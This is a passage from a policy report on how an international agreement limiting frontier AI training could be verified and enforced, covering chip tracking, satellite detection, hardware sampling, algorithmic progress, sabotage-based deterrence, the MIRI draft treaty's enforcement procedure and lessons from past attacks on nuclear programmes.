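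A simpler approach would limit what the chips can do. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving each group of perhaps 128 chips fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside. The group could still answer users in text, but it could not exchange data fast enough to take part efficiently in a large training run. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology.

Most of the other devices are not ready. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one kind of secure processor in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. In August 2026 Barnett wrote that work on monitoring chips still had to advance beyond prototypes and demonstrations, and that the results would have to withstand attack by a state. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026), a joint paper by researchers from the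 two countries and elsewhere, groups the options into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. It describes them as varying in maturity and calls for more research and testing to find arrangements that both sides could accept.

### Chips that nobody has declared

Resident inspectors are little use if the forbidden work happens somewhere else. An honest state will also find it much harder to prove that it has no secret data centre than to show how it uses a known one. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the University of Oxford, lists this difference among the main challenges for verification.

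Scher and Thiergart would rely mainly on tracking chips from the factory and less on searching for hidden buildings. So few companies make advanced chips that inspectors could follow almost every new one to a declared site. If this worked, inspectors would need to search only for hidden chips sold before the agreement began.

The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Koopmanschap and Barten expect that governments could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. However, Epoch AI had identified which buildings housed the chips for only 15 per cent of them, although it was looking only for large sites.

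Satellites can find large data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s needs about 10 megawatts, and its cooling equipment looks out of place on a building of its size. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, an automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Four sites is a tiny sample, and intelligence agencies can probably do better, but smaller data centres look more like ordinary buildings.

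The next table combines their conclusions with the earlier assumptions about chip speed:

| Size of undeclared site | Time to reach the MIRI ban | Largest run in 120 days | Can outsiders find it, if nobody is hiding it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 3 hours | 10^27 FLOP | Yes |
| 10,000 H100s | 28 hours | 10^26 FLOP | Mostly |
| 1,000 H100s | 12 days | 10^25 FLOP | Often not |
| 100 H100s | 4 months | 10^24 FLOP | Rarely |

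Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a state tried to hide a site, others could not rule out one with even 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. The MIRI draft bans unmonitored clusters above 16 H100s, about 1/600 of the size that satellites can reliably find. Governments could therefore enforce that limit only by tracking chips and getting information from people.

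The sites hardest to find are also the least useful. In four months, a site with 100 H100s could train a model with about a third of the compute used for DeepSeek-V3. This would break the treaty, but with present methods it would not bring anyone much closer to superintelligence.

### How long would a hidden project need?

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, published Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China move nearly all AI chips into data centres that both can inspect. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the group estimates that governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a state secretly using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

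Even 1.5 per cent is a lot of computing power, because the total is so large. A reader's comment on a follow-up post to the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* quotes the group's central estimate for a secret Chinese effort begun a year before the deal: the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, before allowing for the chance that others find some of them. If a state could use that many together, it could complete a run a thousand times larger than the MIRI limit in about eight days.

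The AI Futures Project's estimate of a decade or more rests instead on the assumption that a violator needs a long programme of research, in which AI systems improve their successors, and that this takes far longer with less compute. The group's best guess is that a tenth of the compute makes the process six times slower, with an 80 per cent range of 3.5 to 8. If the same ratio holds for a further tenfold cut, a project with a hundredth of the compute would be 36 times slower, with a range of 12 to 64. At the low end of that range, progress that took a year with all the world's chips would take about 12 years.

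So a violator could break the limit within days but take years to win the contest with the same hidden chips. If the AI Futures Project is right, inspectors have enough time that even slow methods such as interviews would probably succeed. But they have almost no time if a single large run could produce a dangerous model. Barnett, who works at MIRI, stresses that nobody can measure in advance how much hidden compute would be too much.

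### Whistleblowers, spies and overlapping checks

Three of the six layers in Baker and colleagues' proposal depend on people: staff interviews, national intelligence, and programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers. Governments could use all three immediately, against any kind of violation. Pasechnik's defection exposed the Soviet germ-weapons programme, but only after it had been running for more than fifteen years.

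A whistleblower scheme works less well when the few people who know about a project are loyal to it. Intelligence agencies can act without the other side's consent but may find it hard to share their evidence. Tips and inspections can support each other, since inspectors can learn from an employee's tip which building to ask to see, and an inspection can produce proof that a government is willing to publish.

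| Method | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales records | How many chips exist and who bought them | Usable now |
| Satellite images and power data | Large undeclared sites | Usable now, weak below about 10 megawatts |
| Resident inspectors | What known laboratories are doing | Usable now if the host agrees |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Almost any violation | Usable now, with unknown reliability |
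| National intelligence | Almost any violation | Usable now, but evidence is hard to share |
| Network taps and power sensors | Whether chips did the declared work | Need development |
| Security features on chips | Where chips are and what they have run | Partly exist, not yet secure against states |

Baker and colleagues describe their six layers as largely independent, and several weak checks can add up to a strong one. If each layer had only a 32 per cent chance of exposing a violation in time, six independent layers would together expose 90 per cent of violations, the value of d in several earlier examples. The three layers that depend on people would expose only 69 per cent on their own. At that rate, a timely loss of 0.3 could not deter a state that would double its payoff by cheating, even if others were certain to respond.

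The 32 per cent is an assumption, and the layers aren't fully independent. A project that very few people know about is harder for whistleblowers, interviewers and spies alike to discover, so the true combined figure would be lower than the one calculated here. Still, the comparison shows how much might depend on devices that nobody has finished building.

### Why deployment breaches are harder to see

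Verification devices help only if nobody has altered them. Aarne and Petrie propose testing a small random sample of finished devices very thoroughly, perhaps one in 1,000. Each altered device then has a 99.9 per cent chance of escaping the test. If a state has altered 1,000 of them, the chance that all escape is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 37 per cent. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

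**1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.**

This assumes that the test always recognises an altered device. The result depends heavily on how many devices the violator needs:

| Altered devices | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.99% |

Sampling therefore suits limits on training but works poorly for limits on deployment, which a state can break with far fewer chips. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of a few chips can run the finished model. Aarne and Petrie note that a few altered chips would be enough to break rules on deployment, and that one might be enough to get a powerful model out of a protected system. To have a 90 per cent chance of catching a state that had altered ten devices, inspectors would have to test about one device in five.

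Many deployment rules also concern things a chip cannot record. As Aarne and Petrie point out, whether a use is harmful often depends on what people do with a computation's results. Inspectors could not tell from any log of a chip's activity whether a human had approved a military strike, for instance. They would need evidence from the people involved, from military records or from the battlefield.

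On the other hand, inspectors usually have longer to find a deployment breach. If they had a 5 per cent chance of discovering a breach each month, they would have a 19 per cent chance of finding a forbidden training run within four months and an 84 per cent chance of finding a forbidden use within three years. A late discovery of a deployment breach also matters less, unless the use is catastrophic or the model is doing research on its own successor. In those cases, inspectors need to find deployment as quickly as training, but it is harder to detect, which is why Barnett thinks it would be far easier to prevent the training of dangerous models than to contain them afterwards.

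### A smaller cluster every year

All these methods work best against large clusters, and better algorithms keep reducing the size that a violator needs. If that size falls threefold each year, as in the MIRI draft, the smallest cluster that inspectors must watch also shrinks to a third of its size each year. Newer estimates of the rate vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study's range of two to six times a year, while Barnett cites estimates from three to 60 times.

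Suppose that training some dangerous model takes 100,000 H100s today. The table gives the time until a smaller cluster could do the same work in the same number of days:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | 10,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 12.6 years |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 8.0 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 4.9 years |
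| 60 times | 7 months | 13 months | 2.1 years |

At the MIRI draft's threefold rate, the necessary cluster would shrink within about two years to the edge of what satellites can find, and in eight years it would fall within the limit for unmonitored chips. At the fastest rate, inspectors would have months before they could no longer rely on satellites.

The fastest rate may be misleading. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models trained with similar amounts of compute and found yearly gains of 0.1 to 1.6 units on its capability scale. With such a wide spread, a few unusual models can greatly change any estimate.

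*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) offers a more encouraging reason for doubt. Its experiments suggest that two changes could account for most of the improvement between 2017 and 2023. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Both helped larger training runs more, so a small hidden cluster would have gained less from them than the average figures imply. But this evidence predates the rise of models that reason at length before answering, so recent progress may have followed a different pattern.

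Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of progress at the threefold rate. Inspectors could plan for a steady decline by lowering the limits each year, but they would have little warning of a jump.

Aarne and Petrie are less worried, because better algorithms also help those with the most chips. If declared laboratories keep advancing, they stay ahead of any small secret project and can use their stronger models to defend against it. This is a good argument for an agreement that slows AI down, such as Plan A, but it doesn't work for a complete halt, because the declared laboratories would stop advancing while the secret project caught up and passed them.

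A halt therefore depends on the MIRI draft's limits on research, which inspectors would also have to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check such limits, some for secret projects and others for known organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, so governments could notice if leading researchers disappeared from public work. Barnett warns that inspectors would learn far less from tracking researchers once AI systems could do the research themselves.

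### Chips that report and chips that refuse

The verification devices could either reveal a violation or prevent it. In the first kind of agreement that Aarne and Petrie consider, chips run whatever their owner wants but can prove to others what they ran, so a state that stops providing proof reveals a violation. In the second kind, chips block forbidden work, and changing their rules requires digital signatures from all or most members.

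With prevention, no government could abandon the limits overnight, because it would first have to make unrestricted chips, which would give others time to respond. In principle, inspectors would also need to see less, because the chips would enforce the rules wherever they were. But Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone can write rules that let a chip detect every dangerous computation, and they expect owners would still have to accept some inspections.

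As in the earlier model, the danger is that one state escapes the restrictions while its rival stays bound. If changing the rules required everyone's consent, the rival could not free its own chips without the violator's signature. Chips that only report would instead leave both states free to race at once.

Suppose, with the values in Aarne and Petrie's main example, that a violator has a 55 per cent chance of winning against a rival that can respond at once and a 90 per cent chance against one whose chips are still restricted. Cheating would then be worth about 0.74 under a reporting agreement and 1.2 once the violator had escaped a preventive one, compared with 1 for complying. Aarne and Petrie conclude that reporting would probably be more stable.

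That conclusion does not hold for very ambitious states, which would cheat even if everyone found out immediately. Prevention might stop such a state, as long as the state could not bypass the controls on the chips.

Reporting also fails if a violation pays off before anyone can react. Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based only on reporting would become unstable if a state could gain a decisive advantage within hours of breaking the rules, but in April 2025 they did not consider this particularly plausible.

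The two approaches could cover different risks. Chips might block a few kinds of work that both sides consider extremely dangerous, such as training above a very high limit, and only report on everything else. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, so that no government could shut down a rival's chips on its own. This safeguard could slow the response to a real breach, particularly if the accused state had a vote.

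## Would threats of sabotage or attack stop a violator?

Sanctions are slow, and a state can keep its forbidden model while under them. An attack could work faster and prevent the gain by disabling the project before it finishes. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that fear of such attacks could hold back a race to superintelligence without any treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper came out in March 2025.

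Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state that tries to dominate others through AI should expect its rivals to disable its project first. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They reason that a state developing superintelligence will either lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and be able to dominate everyone else. Its rivals therefore have a reason to act whichever outcome they think more likely. They also have the means, because large data centres are easy to spy on and hard to protect. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that the United States and China are already in this position, whether or not the two countries recognise it.

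Possible responses escalate from spying to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to spell out this escalation ladder in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited act for the start of a war. They also want data centres built far from cities and left unfortified, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 kept both superpowers open to attack. Inspections would help rivals tell a dangerous project from an ordinary AI service.

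### Breaking the project instead of punishing the state

MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which any state that attacks expects a devastating reply. That threat deters by punishment, which comes after the attack and can be carried out even if the attack succeeds. MAIM relies mainly on deterrence by denial, because the sabotage comes before the project succeeds and is meant to make it fail. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, describe the sabotage as preemption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Only the top of the escalation ladder, where states threaten things unrelated to AI, is deterrence by punishment.

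The earlier sum can include such an attack. Others must detect the violation in time (d) and decide to respond (r), but now the attack must also work. If a is the chance that it does, violation fails to pay when

**d × r × a > (G − 1)/(G − 1 + S).**

Suppose a state could double its payoff by cheating and would lose 0.3 if stopped. To deter it, the three chances must multiply to at least 77 per cent. If each is 90 per cent, the product is only 73 per cent, so the state would still gain by cheating. Each would have to be about 92 per cent.

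The loss may also be much smaller than 0.3. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival destroy it. In that case S is close to zero, and a response could deter the state only if it were certain to come. If the state also wasted money worth 0.05, the chance of a response would need to be 95 per cent. Iklé raised the same objection in 1961 to responses that leave a caught violator no worse off than before.

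Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state that continues its project. The state has to spend money on protecting the project, it may choose less dangerous methods, and its refusal to talk reveals its intentions. They also doubt that any state would continue whatever the consequences. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a way to slow a race, but under an agreement, violators need to end up worse off. The agreement could raise S by making a state caught cheating give up chips it was previously allowed to keep.

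### Where is the line?

A threat deters only if the other side knows what would trigger it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that *Superintelligence Strategy* describes threats against "destabilizing" projects without defining them precisely. Hendrycks has since given the example of thousands of AI systems doing AI research with no human involvement, which he and his co-authors call an intelligence recursion.

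MIRI thinks this line comes too late, because a state that crossed it might be very close to a decisive advantage. States would also approach it gradually, with each new model doing a little more of the research than the last, so no single step would seem worth a war. Forbidding only the dangerous skills is also hard, since a model that is better at ordinary programming is probably better at AI research too.

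MIRI also argues that the plan is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. But a state needs inspections before it can make a believable threat, because without them it can't see whether its rival has crossed the line.

In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, so there would be time to act. They also argue that deterrence can work without an exact line. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Talks between governments could make a vague line clearer over time.

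The comparison with the power grid is weaker than it looks, because a national blackout is a single event that everyone would notice, while AI companies already automate a little more of their research each month. An agreement on compute would help by setting a limit in FLOP that both sides accept in advance. MIRI recommends drawing the line earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, but that would also forbid many harmless projects.

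### What each side can see

Even a clear line is little use if rivals can't tell who has crossed it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives four reasons to expect mistakes:

- Chips and data centres are imperfect signs of progress. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised American officials in January 2025 because its developers had relied partly on better algorithms.
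- A breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it and governments can interpret it.
- Many laboratories, some with several sites, do the work, so there is a great deal to watch.
- Spying that reveals a rival's progress can also be used to copy it, which gives both sides a reason for more secrecy.

A state could therefore miss a real bid for dominance, or attack a project that threatened nobody. The second mistake may be surprisingly likely. Suppose a state would lose 10 if its rival came to dominate it, and would lose 1 by launching an attack that always works. It gains by attacking whenever it thinks the chance of a real bid is above 10 per cent. If its estimates are accurate, about nine out of ten attacks made when the chance is just above 10 per cent would hit harmless projects.

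If the attacker would lose 5 instead, perhaps because the target might retaliate, the threshold rises to 50 per cent. False alarms would be less common, but rivals would also have less reason to fear a response. Only better information reduces both problems. AI Frontiers raises the concern that fear would encourage attacks rather than prevent them, since a state that expects an attack may strike first, and its rival knows this.

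Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is true, but a doctrine that encourages states to prepare attacks makes each misreading more dangerous. Their argument that the threat could push governments to accept inspections is stronger. Whole-lab inspectors, for example, would give a state much better grounds for deciding whether to act than its spies could.

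### Would an attack work, and what would follow?

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence reliable, including clear attribution and near-certainty that a retaliatory strike would succeed. They think most of these conditions are missing in the case of AI. A state can rebuild a destroyed data centre or move its training elsewhere, and it may learn to spread the work over many sites.

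MIRI expects sabotage to slow a project without stopping it, since developers who discover the damage can go back to an earlier copy of the model. It adds that in two series of crisis games, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides but stopped neither. The games suggest that governments could come to accept sabotage as a routine part of racing, though a few games are weak evidence about how real governments would act.

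A delay can still be enough if the attacker can keep imposing it. If sabotage stopped work for four months in every six, a project that needed twelve months of work would take about three years. It would also have to survive detection, sanctions and changes of government throughout. But the target learns from each attack how to defend itself, so later attacks would probably achieve less.

Attacks could also start a larger war. Wildeford and Delaney note that American nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might decide that attacking an American project was more dangerous than letting it continue. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr restates the RAND objections that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that a state that feared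 an attack might race even faster to reach safety first. Each side would also watch the other so nervously that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these critics are judging MAIM by the standards of retaliation. They argue that rivals need only disrupt the project, and that frontier AI depends on huge data centres and a fragile supply of chips. They add that the attacker doesn't have to be identifiable, because the risk of losing the project deters either way. But they also say that early, limited attacks would show a rival that it had crossed a line. An anonymous attack can't do this well, since the rival may blame the wrong country or think it had an accident.

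The objection that there are too many targets is easier to answer. An attacker would have to destroy only the few sites large enough for the forbidden training run, not every chip in the country. This holds for as long as training needs such large sites.

Mazarr would have the two powers promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and make attacks less tempting by dispersing, hiding and protecting the hardware. His RAND colleagues Frelinger and Mueller take a similar approach in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026). Protecting data centres would make a surprise attack less likely to succeed and so calm a crisis. But inspectors can't count hidden and dispersed chips, and other states can't disable them after a breach. An agreement that relies on denial needs its members' data centres to stay visible and vulnerable. A government will accept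 that only if it trusts the others not to attack without cause.

### A threat written into a treaty

The MIRI draft would make the threat explicit. Its authors, Scher and colleagues, argue that similar treaties usually leave the possibility of force unspoken, and that stating it makes the deterrent clearer and allows the treaty to limit it. Articles XI and XII set out the procedure:

1. A member that suspects a breach notifies the accused state, which must acknowledge the concern within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days.
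2. If that does not settle the matter, the accuser can take it to the Executive Council, which may seek more information or order an inspection. The accused state must then open the site within 24 hours.
3. If the Council finds a breach, it can demand more monitoring or the surrender of hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions".
4. Protective Actions include cyber operations, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI facilities. They must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, members first try trade and asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council.
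5. The acting state publishes its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not use the action to seize territory, change a government or take resources.
6. Other members promise not to treat a measured action as a provocation or to answer it with reprisals or sanctions. The Council reviews the action afterwards and can penalise a state that misused its powers.

These deadlines are short for arms control; the Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for a clarification. But on the earlier figures, a site with 100,000 H100s could perform more than 40 times the banned amount of computation during the five days allowed for an answer. The procedure is therefore fast enough to interrupt a run that takes months, but not one that takes only days.

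The legal basis is doubtful too. The draft relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers accept that a state may act against an attack that is about to happen, but far fewer would extend this to a training run, which is not an attack and may never lead to one. Members could agree in advance to accept force on their own territory, but the Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it. The draft's ban on reprisals also could not bind states that never joined.

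Consent in advance has a discouraging precedent. In a 1960 treaty, Cyprus agreed that Britain, Greece and Turkey could each act alone to restore its constitutional order if joint action was impossible. Turkey cited this treaty when it invaded in 1974, and its troops are still there. The MIRI draft bans annexation and permanent occupation, but Turkey has never formally annexed northern Cyprus. Under the draft, a state that wanted to stay could use the same ambiguity by never formally annexing the territory or calling its occupation permanent.

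### Would a nuclear power accept this against itself?

Under the ban on reprisals, the United States would promise in advance not to retaliate if China, the other leading member, destroyed an American data centre on credible evidence of a breach. China would make the same promise. Neither country's legislature seems likely to approve this, and a president seems even less likely to keep the promise after Americans had died. The survey experiment described earlier also suggests that a leader might lose little domestic support by breaking such a promise.

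The clause might have some value after a limited act, such as sabotage that ruined a training run and hurt nobody. A government that wanted to avoid a war could cite the treaty as a reason for restraint. It would also know that the attacker had publicly committed to stopping once the run ended. That would make the attack less frightening than an unexplained one, but only if the government trusted the attacker to keep its promise.

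The acting state would make most of the decisions itself. It would judge whether its evidence is credible and whether the case is an emergency that allows it to skip sanctions, and it may also decide when the threat has ended. The Council would check these judgements only afterwards. Because the Council decides by consensus, either power could presumably block a finding that its own attack was unjustified.

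The arrangement is much less equal for other countries, because the two powers could agree to act against a third state's project without that state having a vote. This may make enforcement against smaller violators more credible than under most treaties, but it would also give smaller countries a reason not to join. Scher and colleagues accept that the Council could grow to include other states with significant power over AI. Each new member would make the Council fairer, but under a consensus rule it would also make decisions easier to block.

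The treaty would do little to strengthen the threat between the United States and China, because each would still have to decide alone whether to attack a nuclear power, as under MAIM. It would set a clearer line for what counts as a violation, give each country a quick way to explain a suspicious project, and place some limits on what an attacker could claim to be doing.

### What attacks did to nuclear programmes

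States have attacked or sabotaged several nuclear programmes, which gives some evidence on how long the delays last and how the targets react.

| Attack | Estimated delay | What the target did next |
|---|---|---|
| Israel bombs an Iraqi reactor, 1981 | Disputed, from none to several years | Built a larger, secret programme |
| Israel bombs a Syrian reactor, 2007 | No known attempt to rebuild | Denied having a reactor and cleared the site |
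| Stuxnet damages Iranian centrifuges, about 2009–10 | From almost none to about two years | Replaced them and expanded |
| Explosion at Iran's Natanz plant, 2021 | About nine months, by early reports | Began enriching uranium to 60 per cent within days |
| Israel and the United States bomb Iranian sites, June 2025 | From a few months to about two years | Kept inspectors out of the bombed sites |

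Israel destroyed Iraq's French-supplied Osirak reactor on 7 June 1981. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and international inspectors were checking the site. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. In a 2011 study based partly on Iraqi sources, the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded that Iraq had only been drifting towards a weapons option before the attack, and that Saddam Hussein ordered a dedicated secret programme after it. By a common estimate, the staff grew from about 400 to 7,000 over the following decade.

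Inspectors discovered the full extent of this work only after the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq was perhaps a few years from a bomb. Defenders of the attack argue that a working reactor might have given Iraq plutonium before it invaded Kuwait. That is possible, but French technicians and inspectors would have made it difficult to divert the material unnoticed. The attack probably delayed Iraq somewhat on one route to a bomb while pushing it onto another that outsiders could not see.

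Israel's attack on Syria went much better. Syria was secretly building a reactor with North Korean help, and Israel destroyed it in September 2007, shortly before it could start operating. President Bush had declined to bomb it. American intelligence agencies were sure that the building was a reactor but had little confidence that it was part of a weapons programme, because nobody had found a plant to extract the plutonium. Israel said nothing in public for more than ten years, which allowed Syria to pretend that nothing important had happened. Syria did not retaliate and is not known to have tried again, although the civil war that began in 2011 would have made a second attempt very hard.

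Stuxnet was a computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, that damaged the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium. MIRI cites it as an example of the limits of sabotage, since it probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have. American officials estimated that it delayed Iran's nuclear programme by up to two years, while some outside analysts thought it made little difference. Iran soon replaced the damaged centrifuges and had about 19,000 installed by the 2015 nuclear deal.

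In April 2021 an explosion cut the power at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant and damaged thousands of centrifuges. Most observers blamed Israel. Iran then enriched uranium to 60 per cent for the first time, which it called a response to the attack. Iran may have wanted to do this anyway to gain leverage in negotiations, but that enrichment started the stockpile that inspectors have been unable to find since 2025.

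### Iran after the bombing

Israel began a much larger campaign on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined it on 22 June. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants. A leaked American assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear program at a few months, while the Pentagon later put it at about two years.

The difference depends partly on what survived, which outsiders still don't know. Associated Press quotes an estimate by Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, that Iran's uranium enriched to 60 per cent would be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors have also never seen a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran told the agency about the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, the day the bombing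 began.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. In June, Iran and the United States signed a preliminary deal to end the war. While the two sides were still negotiating a permanent settlement, Iran promised not to build a nuclear weapon, a pledge that Grossi said needs "very strong" verification (Al-Monitor, *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification*, 2026). Iran has ruled out sending its enriched uranium abroad under any deal with Washington, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

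It is too early to say whether Iran has given up or is trying harder. Iran has lost far more than its programme could have been worth, and there is no public proof that it is building a bomb. But after two rounds of war, the uranium is still not secured, and other governments know less about the programme than before the first round.

Scher and colleagues cite the American and British bombing of Iraq in December 1998 as a precedent for Protective Actions. Iraq had already suspended its weapons programmes by then, as Coe and Vaynman note, so the bombing was partly an attack on weapons that did not exist. Inspectors left just before the bombing and did not return for almost four years. The resulting lack of information about Iraq's weapons helped make the mistaken case for the 2003 invasion.

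The threat of attack may have a better record than attacks themselves. The IAEA and Western governments believe that Iran ended its organised weapons programme in 2003, the year American troops overthrew the government of neighbouring Iraq. Fear of being next probably contributed, though opponents of the Iranian government had also exposed two of its secret sites the year before, and European governments were offering talks. The table leaves out any states that never started a programme because they feared an attack, so it understates how effective the threat is.

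### From reactors to data centres

All five attacks hit countries without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. They offer this as evidence that a frightened state will consider prevention, but it is also evidence that such a state may decide against it. The United States was far stronger than either country at the time, yet it attacked neither, and both built the bomb.

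A small country with a single large data centre, imported chips and no powerful ally would be most like Syria. An attack could set its AI project back by years because it could not easily replace the chips. The United States and China could recover much faster because they have many sites, engineers and, increasingly, their own supplies of chips.

An attack on an AI project also has to come before the training run ends. A finished model is easier to hide than Iran's missing uranium, and bombing the data centre afterwards would destroy only one of the places where it could run.

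Delaying a violator also achieves less for AI than for nuclear weapons. A centrifuge plant needs roughly as many machines after a two-year delay as before it. But if compute needs fall threefold each year, as assumed earlier, a project that needs 100,000 H100s would need only about a ninth as many two years later, which would fit in about the smallest site that satellites can reliably find. The violator could then restart at a site that is harder to detect and to hit. The delay helps only if other governments use it, for example to let sanctions work or to improve their own defences.

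Attacks could also make the next violation harder to detect if the target shuts out inspectors, as Iraq and Iran did. Suppose the chance of detection, d, falls from 90 to 50 per cent. Deterring a state that could double its payoff by violating would then require a loss greater than 1, the agreement's full value to that state, even if others were certain to respond and succeed.

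## Which terms would cut the gain from violation and keep states in?

An agreement's terms can reduce what a violator gains before anyone has to punish it. They can also make a response more likely or more severe. But the same terms bind every government that signs, so a penalty harsh enough to stop cheating may also deter states from joining.

### Letting the others resume

The simplest term would free the other members from the limits as soon as one member breaks the agreement. The violator would then get a short head start instead of years without competition, which lowers G, its payoff from cheating. In the earlier example, freeing the rival's chips cut the value of violation from 1.2 to about 0.74, below the value of 1 for complying.

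A state can resume training quickly only if it keeps its chips linked, its engineers employed and its plans for the next training run up to date. These preparations would also help it cheat, so a resumption clause works best when inspectors can monitor them.

The clause would deter the weaker power much more than the stronger. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang estimates that the United States leads China in AI models by six to nine months and has about seven times as much computing capacity. Suppose these advantages gave the United States a 75 per cent chance of winning an open race. On Aarne and Petrie's main values, the race would be worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.75, or 1.01, to the United States, which would then have no reason to fear that China would resume.

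A government tired of the limits could also falsely accuse its rival to escape them. It would be safer to let the other states match the breach. If one state trained a model at ten times the limit, the others could do the same but go no further. Iklé's objection to restorative measures would still apply, since a violator loses little if its rivals merely catch up, so matching would need an added penalty.

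### Fewer chips, or chips elsewhere

Limiting the number of chips a state may hold lengthens its breakout time. Under the earlier assumptions, 100,000 H100s could finish a training run 1,000 times the MIRI limit in about four months, while 16,000 would need about two years. The longer run gives others more time to detect the violation and respond, so the cap raises d as well as lowering G.

Better algorithms would weaken this protection. They make any compute that escapes the limits more potent, as Carlsmith (2026) points out in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. If compute needs fell threefold in a year, the two-year run would take eight months. At that rate, the cap would have to fall by two-thirds every year to keep the same breakout time.

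Very deep cuts also make hidden chips more valuable. The AI Futures Project expects governments to miss 1.5 per cent of chips. These would matter little if declared stocks stayed intact, but if a treaty eliminated nine-tenths of the declared chips, the hidden ones would equal about 15 per cent of what remained. The compliant states would also have fewer chips to resume with.

Scher and colleagues also mention moving important AI infrastructure into third countries, where others could confiscate or destroy it if its owner left the agreement. This would make a breakout very difficult without reducing the number of chips in use. But it would give the host country great power over both sides, and neither the United States nor China seems likely to put its best data centres where a smaller state could seize them.

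### Chips that need a licence

A chip could also be built to run only while it holds a valid licence, a digitally signed file that expires after a few weeks. The other members could then stop a violator's chips by declining to renew the licence. This would lower G, because the chips would stop before the forbidden run finished. It would also raise r, because the penalty would take effect unless someone acted to prevent it.

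The licence has to expire before a dangerous training run can finish. A site with 100,000 H100s would need four months for such a run, so a one-month licence would be short enough. A site with a million H100s could finish the same run in under 12 days, so it would need a new licence about every week.

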